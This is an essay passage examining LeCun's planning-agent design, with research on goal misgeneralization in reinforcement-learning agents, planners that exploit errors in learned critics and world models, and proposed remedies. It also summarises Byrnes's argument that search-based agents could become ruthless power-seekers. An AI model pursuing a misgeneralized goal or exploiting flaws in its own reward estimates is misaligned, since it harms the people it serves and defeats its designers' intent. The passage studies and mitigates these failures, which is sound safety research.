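**Targets from imagined states.** LeCun's memory also stores states that the world model imagined during planning, and some of these may be impossible. *Mitigating Value Hallucination in Dyna-Style Planning via Multistep Predecessor Models* (Aminmansour, Jafferjee and colleagues, 2020) demonstrates the danger in Borderworld, a grid surrounded by positions the agent can't enter. Moving west almost always takes the agent one position west, so a learned model may predict the same at the western border. The critic's value for the position beyond the border is arbitrary, and experience can't correct it, because the agent can never go there. If that value is high, training raises the value of the real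 position next to it, and the agent may keep walking into the wall.

Aminmansour and colleagues propose running a model backwards from real states, so that the targets always use the values of states the agent has visited. This worked in Borderworld and also made agents more robust on three standard test problems that weren't designed to show the effect. More real experience can help indirectly by improving the world model, but they think it unreasonable to expect a model of a complex environment to become free of errors.

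Imagined states can produce good forecasts without being accurate in every respect. *VPFlow* (2026) trains a world model to predict states from which the critic will forecast the right value, even if those states don't match the encoder's. In a simulated maze, this model's predicted states were much further from the encoder's than an ordinary world model's were, but they led to lower value errors, and the agent reached its goal.

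This is a poor fit for LeCun's design, however, because the intrinsic cost must be computed from the same predicted states. A blade rule that engineers fitted to the encoder's vectors could return almost any value for vectors the encoder would never produce. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) adds that a model trained only to get values right is not trained to stay accurate once the agent's behaviour changes.

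### Learned costs that are not forecasts

The critic also supplies learned costs for subgoals. LeCun's example is a network that measures how far the current state is from satisfying a condition such as "is the nut set on the screw?" Such a cost introduces its own objective rather than predicting the intrinsic cost.

That changes what it means for the critic to be wrong. Engineers can check a forecast about the drawer by waiting ten minutes and comparing it with the intrinsic cost, but no later intrinsic cost shows whether the nut was on the screw. If the network mistakes a nut resting on the screw for one that is threaded, more labelled examples will help. If the configurator chooses "the worktop is empty" as a step towards a tidy kitchen, the network may measure emptiness accurately while the robot throws away the owner's post. More data would not prevent this, because it would only improve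 the network's measurement of emptiness.

In LeCun's scheme for planning in layers, a high-level "action" is a condition that the layer below has to satisfy, and a cost module measures how well it does so. He argues that the agent should learn these intermediate actions instead of receiving a list from its designers. They could then be unnamed latent vectors, so nobody could read them to check whether the subgoals make sense.

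The critic's terms can also come from inverse reinforcement learning, which infers experts' objectives from their behaviour. But many objectives fit the same behaviour. For example, if the cost is zero everywhere, any behaviour is optimal.

Suppose an experienced waiter always takes a two-minute route around the guests instead of a one-minute route that passes close behind one of them. If the cost is the number of minutes plus w for each guest passed closely, any w above 1 explains the waiter's choice. If the robot then finds a shortcut that passes close to one guest but saves five minutes, it takes the shortcut with w = 2 but not with w = 20. More recordings of the waiter's usual choice would fit both values equally well. To narrow the range, the robot would have to see what the waiter does when passing close to a guest would save more time. Even then, it could also learn the waiter's bad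 habits.

These learned costs matter because LeCun doesn't expect the hardwired part to contain all of an agent's values. Dawid and LeCun (2023) write in *Introduction to Latent Variable Energy-Based Models* that changes in the critic represent the influence of "culture, norms, and other people". A robot's critic could learn a norm as a forecast, for instance that reading someone's letters leads to less praise. Experience can correct that forecast, but if it is accurate, the predicted loss of praise will be close to zero whenever nobody will find out. If the robot instead infers from people's behaviour that reading letters is costly in itself, the norm also applies when it is alone, but no later intrinsic cost will show whether it inferred the right norm.

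## Evidence that reinforcement learning agents learn the wrong goal

The critic that confuses heat with steam is an invented example, but researchers have trained real agents that make the same kind of mistake. The reward was correct throughout training, but the agents pursued something else once their surroundings changed. Nearly all the agents were model-free, meaning a trained policy chose each action without a world model or a planner.

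### Coins, cheese and keys

Koch, Langosco and colleagues (2021) gave the first explicit demonstrations in *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They adapted games from Procgen, a set of simple video games that automatically generate new levels to prevent agents from succeeding by memorisation. In one game, CoinRun, the agent starts on the left, has to get past enemies and obstacles, and earns reward only for reaching a coin. The agent trained for 200 million steps on 100,000 levels, all with the coin at the far right.

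In training, the coin was always at the end of the level. The researchers then put it in random places on new levels. The agent still dodged enemies and jumped over obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and carried on to the end.

Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) trained a *CoinRun* agent in the same way and found that the coin had little influence on its behavior. The agent picked up the coin in 59.13% of 50,000 levels where the coin had been moved. A program that moved or jumped to the right at random picked it up in 55.50%, and the small difference may only reflect the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava. On one level, the trained agent kept jumping against the right-hand wall while the coin was visible behind it.

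Koch and colleagues found similar failures in mazes. An agent trained with cheese always in the top right corner went to that corner even when the cheese was somewhere else. In another maze, an agent trained to fetch a yellow gem almost always chose a yellow star over a red gem. That choice was a mistake only if the designers wanted gems, and nothing in training had established whether colour or shape mattered.

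In the keys-and-chests game, the agent earns reward for each chest it opens, and each chest uses up a key. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys, and test levels had twice as many keys as chests. In the test levels, the agent went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless. Occasionally it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the keys displayed in its inventory at the top of the screen. The agent treated keys as an end rather than a means of opening chests, much as in Marklund and colleagues' three-state example, except that here the reward did not include collecting keys.

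Koch and colleagues expect agents to learn a wrong goal more readily if it is simpler than the right one or gives more frequent feedback. "Keep moving right" is a very simple goal, and collecting keys gives more frequent feedback because an agent comes across keys more often than it opens chests.

A few counterexamples in training can make this failure much less common. The researchers trained further CoinRun agents with the coin in a random place on 1%, 2%, 5% or 10% of training levels, and the agents skipped the coin less often as the share rose. A reader of *Empirical Observations of Objective Robustness Failures*, a forum post by jbkjr and Langosco (2021) about the same experiments, worked out from the chart that 2% was enough to cut the failure to about a third, although the agent also died or got stuck more often. To use this method on a household robot, someone would first have to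 realise which features of its training happen to coincide with the intended goal.

### The policy and the critic learned different goals

These agents are actor-critics. One network produces both the policy's next action and the critic's estimate. Training uses the critic's estimates to improve the policy, but the agent doesn't use them when it acts. As jbkjr and Langosco point out, the policy can therefore choose actions that the critic rates as poor.

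Koch and colleagues tested both parts of the CoinRun agent. They ran the critic on 950 images from different stages of the levels, with and without a coin in view. Its value estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference. So the critic had also learned the wrong goal, even though every reward in its training was correct.

In the next experiment, the agent could pass through the end wall. The critic's estimate peaked just to the left of the wall, where the coin used to be, so an agent that followed its critic would have stopped there or turned back. The agent reached the wall 114 times and ran through it every time. The critic had learned to assign high value to being at the wall and the policy had learned to move right, but neither had learned to favour the coin.

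In LeCun's design, the critic's mistake would matter more, because the planner uses the critic's output to choose actions. Suppose touching the coin has an intrinsic cost of −10 and ends the level, and everything else costs 0. The planner adds up the intrinsic costs of the next five steps and the critic's forecast for the last state. The forecast depends only on how close the end wall is, so it is −6 for the state five steps to the right and −4 for the state five steps to the left.

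If the coin is three steps to the left, the cost is −10 for going left and −6 for going right, so the agent gets the coin. If the coin is twenty steps to the left, no five-step plan reaches it. The cost of going left is then −4, so the agent runs right, away from the coin. The hardwired cost makes the agent pursue the coin only when the coin is within reach of its plans.

Engineers could easily miss such a fault. An earlier analysis of a CoinRun agent had suggested that its critic assigned value to the coin. When jbkjr and Langosco applied the same tools to levels with moved coins, the coin generally no longer raised the critic's value estimate. The commenter Jacob Hilton pointed out that these levels also looked slightly different from the agent's training levels, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of moving the coin. Still, anyone who had inspected the critic only with coins in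 their usual place would probably have concluded that it assigned value to them.

Policies expressed as decision trees are easier to check. In a case study in *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026), the goal was always in the top right corner of a small grid, and the tree showed clearly that the agent had solved that one grid without learning the general task.

### Ignoring a visible reward

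Armstrong and colleagues give a compact formal definition of goal misgeneralization. Let π be the agent's policy, R the intended reward and R′ some other reward, and let π^R and π^R′ be the policies that maximise them. In the training environments,

π ≈ π^R′ ≈ π^R

while in the new environments π is still close to π^R′, but π^R′ is no longer close to π^R.

It can be hard to tell whether an agent has a different goal or is just behaving oddly. Koch and colleagues calculate the probability that a path through a grid came from an agent heading for some square, rather than from a "device" that reacts by a fixed rule to whatever is in front of it. In tests on paths they constructed, the probability of an agent was 99.99% when the path led efficiently to where the goal used to be, and about 7% when it mostly wandered at random. The calculation quickly becomes intractable in large environments.

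*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) adds that the agent must still be capable of the intended task in the new setting, meaning it could succeed with a little extra training. The paper's definition doesn't require the agent to represent a goal internally.

Their most striking example is an existing agent that nobody had designed to fail. It had to visit coloured spheres in an order that changed from episode to episode. In training, an expert bot visited them in the right order, and the agent learned to follow it. When the researchers substituted a bot that used a wrong order, the agent followed that one too and was penalised repeatedly, though standing still or moving at random would usually have scored 0 or 1. The agent received its past rewards as an input, so it had the information it needed to change its behaviour.

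LeCun's planner should do better in this situation because it scores every plan with the intrinsic cost, but only if its world model predicts that the next sphere brings a penalty. If the model had learned only that following the bot leads to low cost, the planner would follow the bot too.

An agent's own success can also take it into unfamiliar situations. In Shah and colleagues' Monster Gridworld, an agent gains 1 point of reward for each apple it collects and loses 1 each time it collides with a monster. Shields destroy monsters but give no reward. An agent trained on 25-step episodes almost always had monsters around it during training. In 200-step episodes, it often destroyed them all and then kept collecting shields when it could have been collecting apples. Training on 100-step episodes fixed this, because those episodes included periods without monsters.

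Another of their agents kept learning throughout, as LeCun's critic would. It earned reward by chopping down trees, which grow back more slowly the fewer there are. The agent got better at chopping until it had felled nearly all of them, and it learned to chop sustainably only after a long period with almost no reward. When trees couldn't grow back once the last one was gone, the agent never recovered. A critic that keeps learning would soon stop predicting a coin at the end wall, and going there for nothing does little harm, but leaving a knife in the low drawer could do serious harm before the critic learned to predict it.

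### Training on the levels where the agent does worst

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) shows that how many unusual levels an agent needs depends on what its training optimises. The main example is again a mouse looking for cheese, which is usually in the top left corner. The paper calls a level "distinguishing" if a mouse can lose reward in it by heading for the corner. Let α be the share of distinguishing levels in training, β their share after deployment, and C the loss that pursuing the corner can cause in each of them. Returns lie between 0 and 1.

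Ordinary training maximises the average return. If α is 1%, a mouse that always runs to the corner loses at most 0.01 on average. Training rarely finds the exact optimum, and if it can stop within ε = 0.01 of it, it can produce this mouse. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that whenever α ≤ ε, some policy that is good enough in training pursues the wrong goal perfectly after deployment and falls short on the right one by more than βC. With β = 1 and C = 0.8, that policy loses more than 0.8 out of a possible 1.

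The theorem shows only that this can happen. A similar lemma about training in general, in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026), states that if the environment is ambiguous between two goals, the agent may pursue the wrong one in new situations.

The alternative is to minimise regret, the gap between the best achievable return on a level θ and the policy's own return:

G(π; θ) = max over π′ of V(π′; θ) − V(π; θ)

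An adversary picks the mix of levels Λ on which the policy's average regret is highest, and training looks for the policy that does best against this adversary:

minimise over π, maximise over Λ: G(π; Λ)

If a mouse seeks the corner, the adversary can give it only mazes where the cheese is elsewhere. A mouse that can see the whole maze could in principle act optimally in every maze, so the lowest possible worst-case regret is 0. A policy whose worst-case regret is at most ε therefore has a regret of at most ε on any mix of mazes the adversary could choose, including the mix it meets after deployment.

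Abdel Sadek and colleagues trained agents in three grid-worlds. In one, the cheese was usually in the corner; in another, it was usually on a dish; and the third was a version of keys and chests. They varied the share of training levels that distinguished the intended goal from the wrong one, from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10. With ordinary training on random levels, agents learned the wrong goal until that share reached about 10% in the corner and keys worlds and about 1% in the dish world.

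Methods based on regret mostly did better. One stores and replays levels on which the agent's estimated regret was high, and another also makes edited copies of those levels. In the corner world, every version produced the right goal at a share of 1%. When the researchers gave the editing method exact regrets, computed by solving each level with a graph algorithm, it was robust in all three worlds even at a share of 1 in 100,000.

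Outside toy environments, nobody knows the best achievable return, so researchers have to estimate regret. In practice, they use the highest return the agent has ever achieved on the level. This works badly in keys and chests, because an agent rarely does well by luck on a level with ten keys and only three chests, so the estimate understates how much better the agent could do. With this estimate, the editing method did worse than ordinary training.

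The method also needs distinguishing levels to train on. If there are none, the adversary has to create them, which the editing method can do only if its edits can move the cheese. The reward also has to be correct in these unusual levels. LeCun's design could have an advantage here, since a hardwired cost that measures the right thing can score situations that nobody has labelled. Abdel Sadek and colleagues mention learned world models as one place to train on such situations, and LeCun's agent already has such a model, although their theorem covers only policies and so does not apply to critics.

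### Guessing which reward was meant

Software can try to infer the reward for unusual levels when the levels are available but their rewards are not. Armstrong and colleagues let an agent explore 50 CoinRun levels in which the coin had been moved, without giving it any reward information. A proprietary algorithm called ACE compared images from these levels with rewarded and unrewarded images from training. It produced two candidate reward functions, one for reaching the right-hand end of the level and one for getting the coin.

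An agent that maximised the average of the two candidate rewards got the coin on 65.42% of levels. Alternatively, a person could look at one typical image for each candidate and choose the right reward. With this single bit of feedback and 100,000 more training steps, the agent got the coin on 71.70% of levels.

Armstrong and colleagues present this as evidence that the problem is solvable. The result is a clear improvement, but the agent still missed more than a quarter of the coins. The right goal also has to be among the candidates, and there are many more possible goals in a kitchen than the two obvious ones in CoinRun.

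In *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization*, Nait El Barj and Sautory (2024) used the language model GPT-4 Turbo instead of a person. They paused an agent's training in the cheese maze two-thirds of the way through and gave GPT-4 Turbo 300 of the agent's runs. In 80% of queries, it pointed out that the cheese and its location were indistinguishable. It suggested varying the location, so the researchers ran the agent in mazes with the cheese placed anywhere, had GPT-4 Turbo compare about 1,800 pairs of runs, and trained a reward model on its preferences. The agent then finished its training in the original mazes with the new reward.

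They repeated the experiment with the training cheese confined to regions of different sizes in the corner. The new reward improved generalisation for seven sizes and made little difference for three. It didn't help at size 1, where the cheese was always exactly in the corner. That makes sense, because the agent went back to mazes where going to the corner and going to the cheese are the same behaviour. A better reward function can't teach an agent to distinguish two goals if it never practises where they differ. Likewise, a perfect intrinsic cost can't correct a critic that has seen only steaming pans.

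### Goals left over from earlier training

A robot's critic might learn first in a test kitchen and later in someone's home, so it matters whether the goals it learned first persist. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) studied this question with policies rather than critics. They trained agents in small mazes to reach an object with a particular colour and shape, such as a red cross, and then trained copies of those agents to reach a different object. They gave each of the 108 resulting agents a choice between two objects, testing 276 pairs in 100 mazes each.

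The agents' choices were surprisingly consistent. Scores fitted to each agent's choices, one per object, correctly predicted which of two objects it chose more often in about 90% of held-out pairs. Shape usually mattered more than colour. Koch and colleagues' agent, however, had followed colour, preferring the yellow star to the red gem, so it seems hard to know in advance which feature an agent will learn to pursue.

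Features from the first stage kept much of their value after the second stage, even when the second object lacked them. Brown and Young explain this with a model in which an agent values an object by adding up the values of its features. In the model's simplest form, training on an object raises its total to a fixed target by adding an equal share of the missing amount to each feature's value. The table gives an example with a target of 4.

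| | Red | Cross | Diamond | Total for a red cross | Total for a red diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| After training on red crosses | 2 | 2 | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| After further training on red diamonds | 3 | 2 | 1 | 5 | 4 |

The agent now fetches red diamonds successfully when the maze contains nothing else. But it prefers a red cross, which the second stage never rewarded. Because the color red already had some value, the agent needed to learn less about diamonds.

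The full model also allows agents to learn some features faster than others and to confuse features with one another. When Brown and Young fitted it only to agents with one stage of training, it still predicted the preferences of agents with two. A version that left out the order of the stages predicted them nearly as well, so order has a fairly small effect.

The researchers used one learning algorithm, one type of network and one training run for each sequence of goals. They also say that methods that choose actions by learned values still need testing. Those methods would be closer to a planner that relies on a critic.

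### Agents that plan with a learned model

Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022), in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, argue that planning can make a wrong goal more harmful. They consider an agent that, like the 2018 agent PlaNet, plans with two learned models. The transition model, p(sₜ | sₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁), predicts the next state, and the reward model, p(rₜ | sₜ), predicts the reward in that state. If the reward model is systematically biased, a better transition model makes the agent more competent at pursuing the wrong goal.

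A better world model would make the robot more dangerous if its critic underestimates the danger of the low drawer. With a poor world model, the robot might misjudge the handle and fail to open the drawer in six attempts out of ten, leaving six knives on the worktop and putting the other four within the toddler's reach, whereas with a perfect one it would put all ten within reach.

Ngo and colleagues offer this as an argument, not an experimental result, and I find it convincing but incomplete. In LeCun's agent, it applies to the critic but not to a correctly hardwired cost. They also omit that a better world model can help if the agent uses it to plan further ahead and rely less on the critic.

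There seem to be no published tests of goal misgeneralization in Dreamer, MuZero or TD-MPC2, the obvious agents to test. Dreamer trains its policy inside a learned world model, and MuZero uses one to search through possible moves. A simple test would be to train a planner on CoinRun with the coin always at the end of the level, give it an exact formula for whether it has touched a coin, and then move the coin. Repeating the test with longer and shorter plans would show how much the hardwired formula helps.

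Until someone runs such a test, the model-free results are the best evidence available, but they are more relevant to some parts of LeCun's agent than to others. They apply almost directly to the fast policy of Mode-1, which also chooses actions without computing a cost. If every plan it learned to copy moved the agent right, "move right" would fit those plans perfectly. The results for the CoinRun critic are quite relevant too, since LeCun's critic also learns from recorded costs. The model-free results are much weaker evidence about the intrinsic cost, because none of these agents could use a reward formula to evaluate a plan.

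*Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives some indirect evidence from planning agents that generate their own targets, somewhat like the subgoals in LeCun's design. It argues that an estimator that rejects bad targets can reduce goal misgeneralization, and that it does this better when it makes fewer mistakes about what the agent can reach. But the end wall in CoinRun is easy to reach, so a check on reachability alone wouldn't reject it.

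A hardwired cost should also help when a learned world model mispredicts reward. *Deep SPI* (2025) points out that such a model is reliable only near the paths the agent took while collecting its data. In an illustrative example, the model predicts a reward of 20 for a state whose true reward is negative. A fixed formula would avoid this error if it could measure the state correctly.

Even a correct reward formula can fail if the world model predicts states that could never occur. *Learning the Reward Function for a Misspecified Model* (2018) uses a simple shooting game in which a flawed model may predict a garbled image after a shot hits the bullseye. For planning, the garbled image should get the bullseye's reward of 20 because it stands for a bullseye, but a formula written for real images may give it a different value. In the paper's experiments, even "perfect" reward functions could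 lead to catastrophic planning failures, while a reward model trained to suit the flawed predictions could produce good plans. A hardwired intrinsic cost can't be adjusted to the world model's errors in this way.

CoinRun's software detects when the agent touches the coin, but LeCun's agent would need a learned rule to recognise the coin. If every coin in the labelled examples lay beside the end wall, the rule might detect the wall instead.

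*Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) describes a test for this kind of error. An agent moves through a grid where ripples disappear whenever it stops. In good runs it stops at the goal, so a reward model that learns from them could mistake still water for the goal. In one version, obstacles sometimes stop the agent elsewhere, which makes the reward model more likely to learn the difference. If engineers froze a reward model that still confused the two and used it as a hardwired intrinsic cost, the planner could lower that cost by stopping anywhere.

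## How planning seeks out a critic's errors

A critic whose forecasts are almost right on average can still badly mislead a planner. The planner compares many plans and carries out the one with the lowest estimated total cost. That estimate may be low because the plan is good or because the critic has underestimated its cost, so the chosen plan is more likely than a random one to contain a large underestimate.

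### Ten candidates or a thousand

Suppose a robot compares plans that all have a true cost of 10. The critic's forecasts are right on average, but each has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. The more plans the robot compares, the further the lowest forecast tends to fall below 10.

| Plans compared | Expected forecast for the chosen plan | How much better it looks than it is |
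|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0 | 0 |
| 10 | 8.5 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 7.5 | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 6.8 | 3.2 |
| 1,000,000 | 5.1 | 4.9 |

*Decision System Engineering* (2026) gives the gap as σ × m_N, where σ is the standard deviation of the errors and m_N is the expected maximum of N draws from a standard bell curve. Decision analysts call the resulting disappointment the optimizer's curse, a name that *Optimizer's Information Criterion* (2023) credits to a 2006 paper by Smith and Winkler. Auctions have a similar problem, because the highest bidder is often the one who overestimated the item's value the most. When oil companies bid for leases on Alaska's North Slope in 1969, the winning bids totaled $900 million and the second-highest bids $370 million.

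The robot loses nothing here, since all the plans are equally good. Suppose instead that the true costs also vary, with a standard deviation of 1. The lowest of 1,000 forecasts is then about 4.6 below the average, and about half of that, 2.3, is real improvement. With ten plans, the real improvement is 1.1. So a longer search makes the forecast more over-optimistic but still finds a better plan.

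That can change if the critic occasionally makes enormous errors. Suppose it is exactly right except for one plan in a thousand, which it scores at 5 although its true cost is 25. Every other plan costs at least 8. The critic's average error is only 0.02, but the planner picks a misjudged plan whenever its candidates include one. The chance of that is 1% with ten candidates, 63% with a thousand, and almost 100% with ten thousand.

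*Whether or Where?* (2026) tested this for software that generates N options and keeps the one with the best estimated score. When the errors in the scores followed a bell curve, the true quality of the chosen option kept rising as N grew to 512, the largest number tested, and the paper proves that it would keep rising beyond that. With heavy-tailed errors, which are extreme much more often, quality typically rose and then fell. When the tails were only slightly heavy, the fall came only after 512 options, so a test with a few hundred options would have missed it.

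Errors that all the plans share do less harm, because they don't affect the ranking. If any two plans' errors have a correlation of 0.75, the gap for 1,000 plans halves, from 3.2 to 1.6. Errors that only some plans share are worse. If the critic underestimates the cost of every plan that ends with a knife in a low drawer, even a short search will probably find one, and comparing it with similar plans won't reveal the mistake.

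A planner that follows the slope of the cost, as LeCun proposes, can find errors without trying many candidates. Suppose a plan consists of 100 numbers, and raising or lowering any of them by 1 shifts the critic's error by 0.1. If the planner randomly raises or lowers each number by 1, the shifts mostly cancel, leaving an error of about 1. The best of 1,000 such plans would again look about 3.2 better than it is. But by following the slope, the planner can move every number in the direction that makes the plan look better, so a single plan can look 10 better than it is.

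A low average error therefore guarantees little. *Actionable Organizational States and Decision Complexity* (2026) gives a simple bound. If no estimate is wrong by more than ε, and the search gets within δ of the best estimate, the chosen plan is at most

2ε + δ

worse than the best one. A longer search can reduce δ but not ε, which has to cover the largest error on any available plan. *Two Actions from One State* (2026) proves a related bound for JEPA planners, and it too depends on the world model's largest error among the candidates, not its average error.

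### Byrnes's inventive planner

Byrnes's worry about how the critic will generalise to unfamiliar plans becomes more serious when an inventive AI searches through them. The AI searches for plans that the critic gives a low cost, including any strange plan whose very low cost is a mistake. Such a plan would look to the AI like a clever, unconventional solution, though people would say it exploits a fault in the critic.

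The argument assumes that the critic makes the dangerous kind of error, rating some plans much too highly. Some critics err the other way, like the one in *Dream-MPC* that underestimated rewards, and a planner would pass over the plans they underrate. But many underestimates don't cancel out one large overestimate, because the planner needs to find only one plan that looks much too good.

The planner also has to be able to find the plans that the critic misjudges. A robot that tries 300 variations on a familiar arm movement is unlikely to come across a plan for a new technology. Byrnes's argument is therefore much stronger for an AI scientist than for a robot that clears tables, and it gets stronger as planners improve.

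The outcome also depends on which module is wrong. If the world model mispredicts the result of a plan, the plan will often just fail, as when a gripper misses a cup. In Byrnes's case, the world model can be right and the critic wrong, so the agent competently brings about a situation it has misjudged. Even then, the result could be useless rather than harmful. Byrnes expects the agent's motivations to be weird and hard to predict, and guesses that they are more likely to add to its reasons for seeking power than to counteract them. This guess depends on his earlier argument that power helps with almost any goal.

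*H-JEPA might be technically alignable in a modified form*, a forum reply to Byrnes, suggests relying on scientific models instead of intuitive guesses. It also proposes a module that watches for unfamiliar situations and for plans driven unusually strongly by the agent's non-social costs. Such a plan would make the agent reconsider at a more abstract level. The post offers no firm guarantee, since this module could fail too. A commenter replied that they had no idea what code would implement the proposal.

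Byrnes has since broadened his claim. In *RL and search is a terrifying way to build AGI* (July 2026), he argues that algorithms that choose actions by reinforcement learning and search would tend to produce ruthless AI if they worked at all. He excludes today's language models because he thinks they still get most of their abilities from imitation. LeCun's planner chooses actions by search, so the claim applies to it.

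### How longer searches made plans worse

Planning experiments have measured a similar effect, mostly with errors in the world model. In *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, Tian, Wen and Li (2026) used the cross-entropy method, the same kind of search as in the robot-arm experiments, and ran the current plan in a simulator after every round. In a task where the agent had to get through a door in a wall, the share of plans that worked fell from 56% after 11 rounds to 39% after 30 and 28% after 60, while the predicted cost kept falling.

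By round 30, the search was failing 52% of the problems it had solved at some point. At round 10, an average of 85% of the predicted cost difference between candidates reflected a difference in true cost. At round 20, only 44% did, so the planner was choosing mainly on the basis of the model's errors.

The effect is common but not universal. Seven of 13 combinations of world model, task and search method lost between 14% and 68% of the problems they had solved, while the other six lost at most 8%.

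Tian and colleagues traced the failures in the wall task to a mistake in the training data. In the images, the agent moved two units for each unit of action, but in the recorded positions it moved only one. The model learned both, so it predicted only half the change in position that an action would cause. The search exploited this error by choosing actions that were too large. It is encouraging that engineers could find and fix the cause of such a serious failure, but the model's error on validation data had looked normal. *VPFlow* includes a more extreme case, in which the prediction error fell almost to zero because the encoder had collapsed, and the agent never reached its goal.

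Following the slope can make matters worse. In *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (2025), Agrawal, Kalra and colleagues, including LeCun, compared an agent's predicted distance to the goal in a maze with its actual distance. The gap grew as a slope-following planner improved its plan, while the cross-entropy method produced almost no gap. One explanation they suggest is that following the slope leads smoothly into latent states unlike any in the training data. Tian and colleagues also found that the cross-entropy method lost no problems in a maze with the same world model, but their wall task results show that it isn't robust in general.

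The planners in these two studies minimise a distance to a goal image and have no separate critic. The best evidence about critics comes from reinforcement learning. The TD-MPC2 results showed that a critic inside a planner can overestimate rewards several times over. The problem is especially clear in offline reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from a fixed set of recordings and cannot try actions out. Training favours actions the critic rates highly, including ones absent from the recordings, and no new experience corrects the ratings.

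In *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*, Ni, Derman and colleagues (2025) removed the usual safeguards against this and varied how long the world model ran before the critic's estimate took over. With the strictest cut-off, the agent scored close to zero on 16 datasets, and the critic's values were far higher than the agent's performance justified. The best setting let a simulation continue until the model's uncertainty exceeded anything in the recordings, which often took 64 to 512 steps and gave the critic's estimate much less weight.

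### Several models, and a penalty for doubt

Engineers can train several critics and average their forecasts. If four critics make independent errors, the error of their average has half the standard deviation of a single critic's error, and the best of 1,000 plans looks only 1.6 better than it is. Four critics take about four times the computation of one, and averaging doesn't reduce errors they share. Critics trained only in homes without toddlers will probably all rate the low drawer as safe.

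Ni and colleagues used 100 small world models together. With 20, the average score on a set of simulated walking and running tasks fell from 80.1 to 71.6, and with five it fell to 65.9. Running 100 models would be much harder if each had billions of parameters, like the largest world models for robot arms.

The planner can also use disagreement among models as a measure of uncertainty and add a multiple of it to the forecast cost. Suppose a familiar plan has a forecast cost of 9 and an uncertainty of 0.5, while a strange one has a forecast cost of 6 and an uncertainty of 4. Adding the full uncertainty gives totals of 9.5 and 10, so the planner chooses the familiar plan. Adding half gives 9.25 and 8, so it chooses the strange one.

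No single multiple of the uncertainty suits every situation. In *Reward Selection with Noisy Observations*, Azizzadenesheli, Dang and colleagues (2023) studied a choice among boxes with hidden rewards, given a noisy estimate of each reward and the exact accuracy of each estimate. They proved that choosing the highest estimate can be arbitrarily bad compared with the best possible rule, even after subtracting a multiple of the uncertainty from each estimate. A robot's situation is harder because it must also estimate its uncertainty.

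Tian and colleagues compared several remedies on the wall task, each with a single plan and no replanning.

| Remedy | Success |
|---|---|
| None | 39% |
| Keep actions within the range of the training data | 52% |
| Stop the search early | 56% |
| Penalise disagreement among five world models | 61% |
| Check that the actions fit the predicted states | 76% |
| Retrain the world model on corrected data | 82% |

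The check on actions uses a small extra network to estimate the combined movement needed to get from one predicted state to the next. The planner then penalises a plan whose actions don't add up to that movement. The check increased planning time by at most 3.1% in the main tests, but it brought no significant gain for planners that rarely lost a solved problem, and in one block-pushing test success fell from 67% to 52%. It also can't detect a critic's error about a correctly predicted state, because the actions and the predictions would agree.

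### Learning from the planner's own plans

Another remedy is to let the planner find the errors and then train on them. Agrawal and colleagues had a gradient-based planner propose plans, ran the plans in a simulator, and retrained the world model on the results. Success rose from 68% to 88% in the maze but stayed at 76% in the block-pushing task and 80% in the wall task. They concluded that adding data from unfamiliar states was not enough.

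Training the model on slightly altered data worked better. The researchers changed recorded states and actions in the direction that most increased the model's error, then trained the model to predict the original outcome. This smoothed the cost surface that the planner follows, leaving fewer false low points. Success rose to 98% in the maze, 92% in block-pushing and 96% in the wall task, which matched or beat the cross-entropy method in about a tenth of the time. The method doesn't need a simulator, but changes that are too large can make planning worse.

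They applied both methods to world models, not critics, but there is some evidence that planner-generated experience helps critics too. In *Dream-MPC*'s tests, TD-MPC2's critic still underestimated rewards after training with the planner, but by much less than without it. Collecting such experience with a household robot can be dangerous, though, unless engineers have a simulator that includes young children. Each round of training also produces a slightly different critic, and the next search can find its remaining errors.

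LeCun's design already includes replanning, which gives the robot a new intrinsic cost value after every action or two. In Tian and colleagues' wall task, with the search limited to ten rounds, the first plan succeeded 54% of the time, and a second plan raised the success rate to 88%.

Replanning works well when a mistake soon becomes visible and the robot can still undo it. If the knife is closer to someone's arm than predicted, recomputing the intrinsic cost will reveal the error, provided the encoder detects the arm. But the intrinsic cost of putting the knife in the drawer remains zero until the toddler opens the drawer. Each time the robot replans before then, it uses the same critic and gets the same reassuring forecast.

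### Staying close to the familiar

Designers could instead penalise plans that lead to unfamiliar states, but this depends on how well familiarity is measured. Tian and colleagues tested whether the distance between a plan's final predicted state and the nearest training example could distinguish failing plans from successful ones. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance, it scored 0.47 in the wall task and 0.46 in a task with a robot arm and a cube. The search had chosen plans whose predicted final states looked like the goal, which was familiar, so even failing plans were predicted to end in familiar states.

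Keeping behaviour familiar works better in some cases. Lin and colleagues trained TD-MPC2's fast policy to stay close to actions that the planner had already taken, without restricting the planner. This greatly reduced the critic's overestimates and more than doubled the average score on a set of simulated humanoid tasks. A policy that only imitated the planner did almost as well on the two tasks where they tried it.

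Byrnes sees "a kernel of a promising research direction" in penalizing an AI for leaving familiar territory. But he objects that the most obvious versions would cripple the AI's ability to learn, make new connections and do research, because it would reject unfamiliar plans.

An example from Ni and colleagues shows how penalizing uncertainty can keep an agent from finding a better option. The agent can play two slot machines, but its recordings cover only the first, which pays out half the time. With a large enough penalty, the agent never tries the second machine, even if that machine almost always pays out. Without the penalty, it tries the second machine briefly, then keeps playing whichever is better. The agent loses a little if the second machine is worse and gains a lot if it is better.

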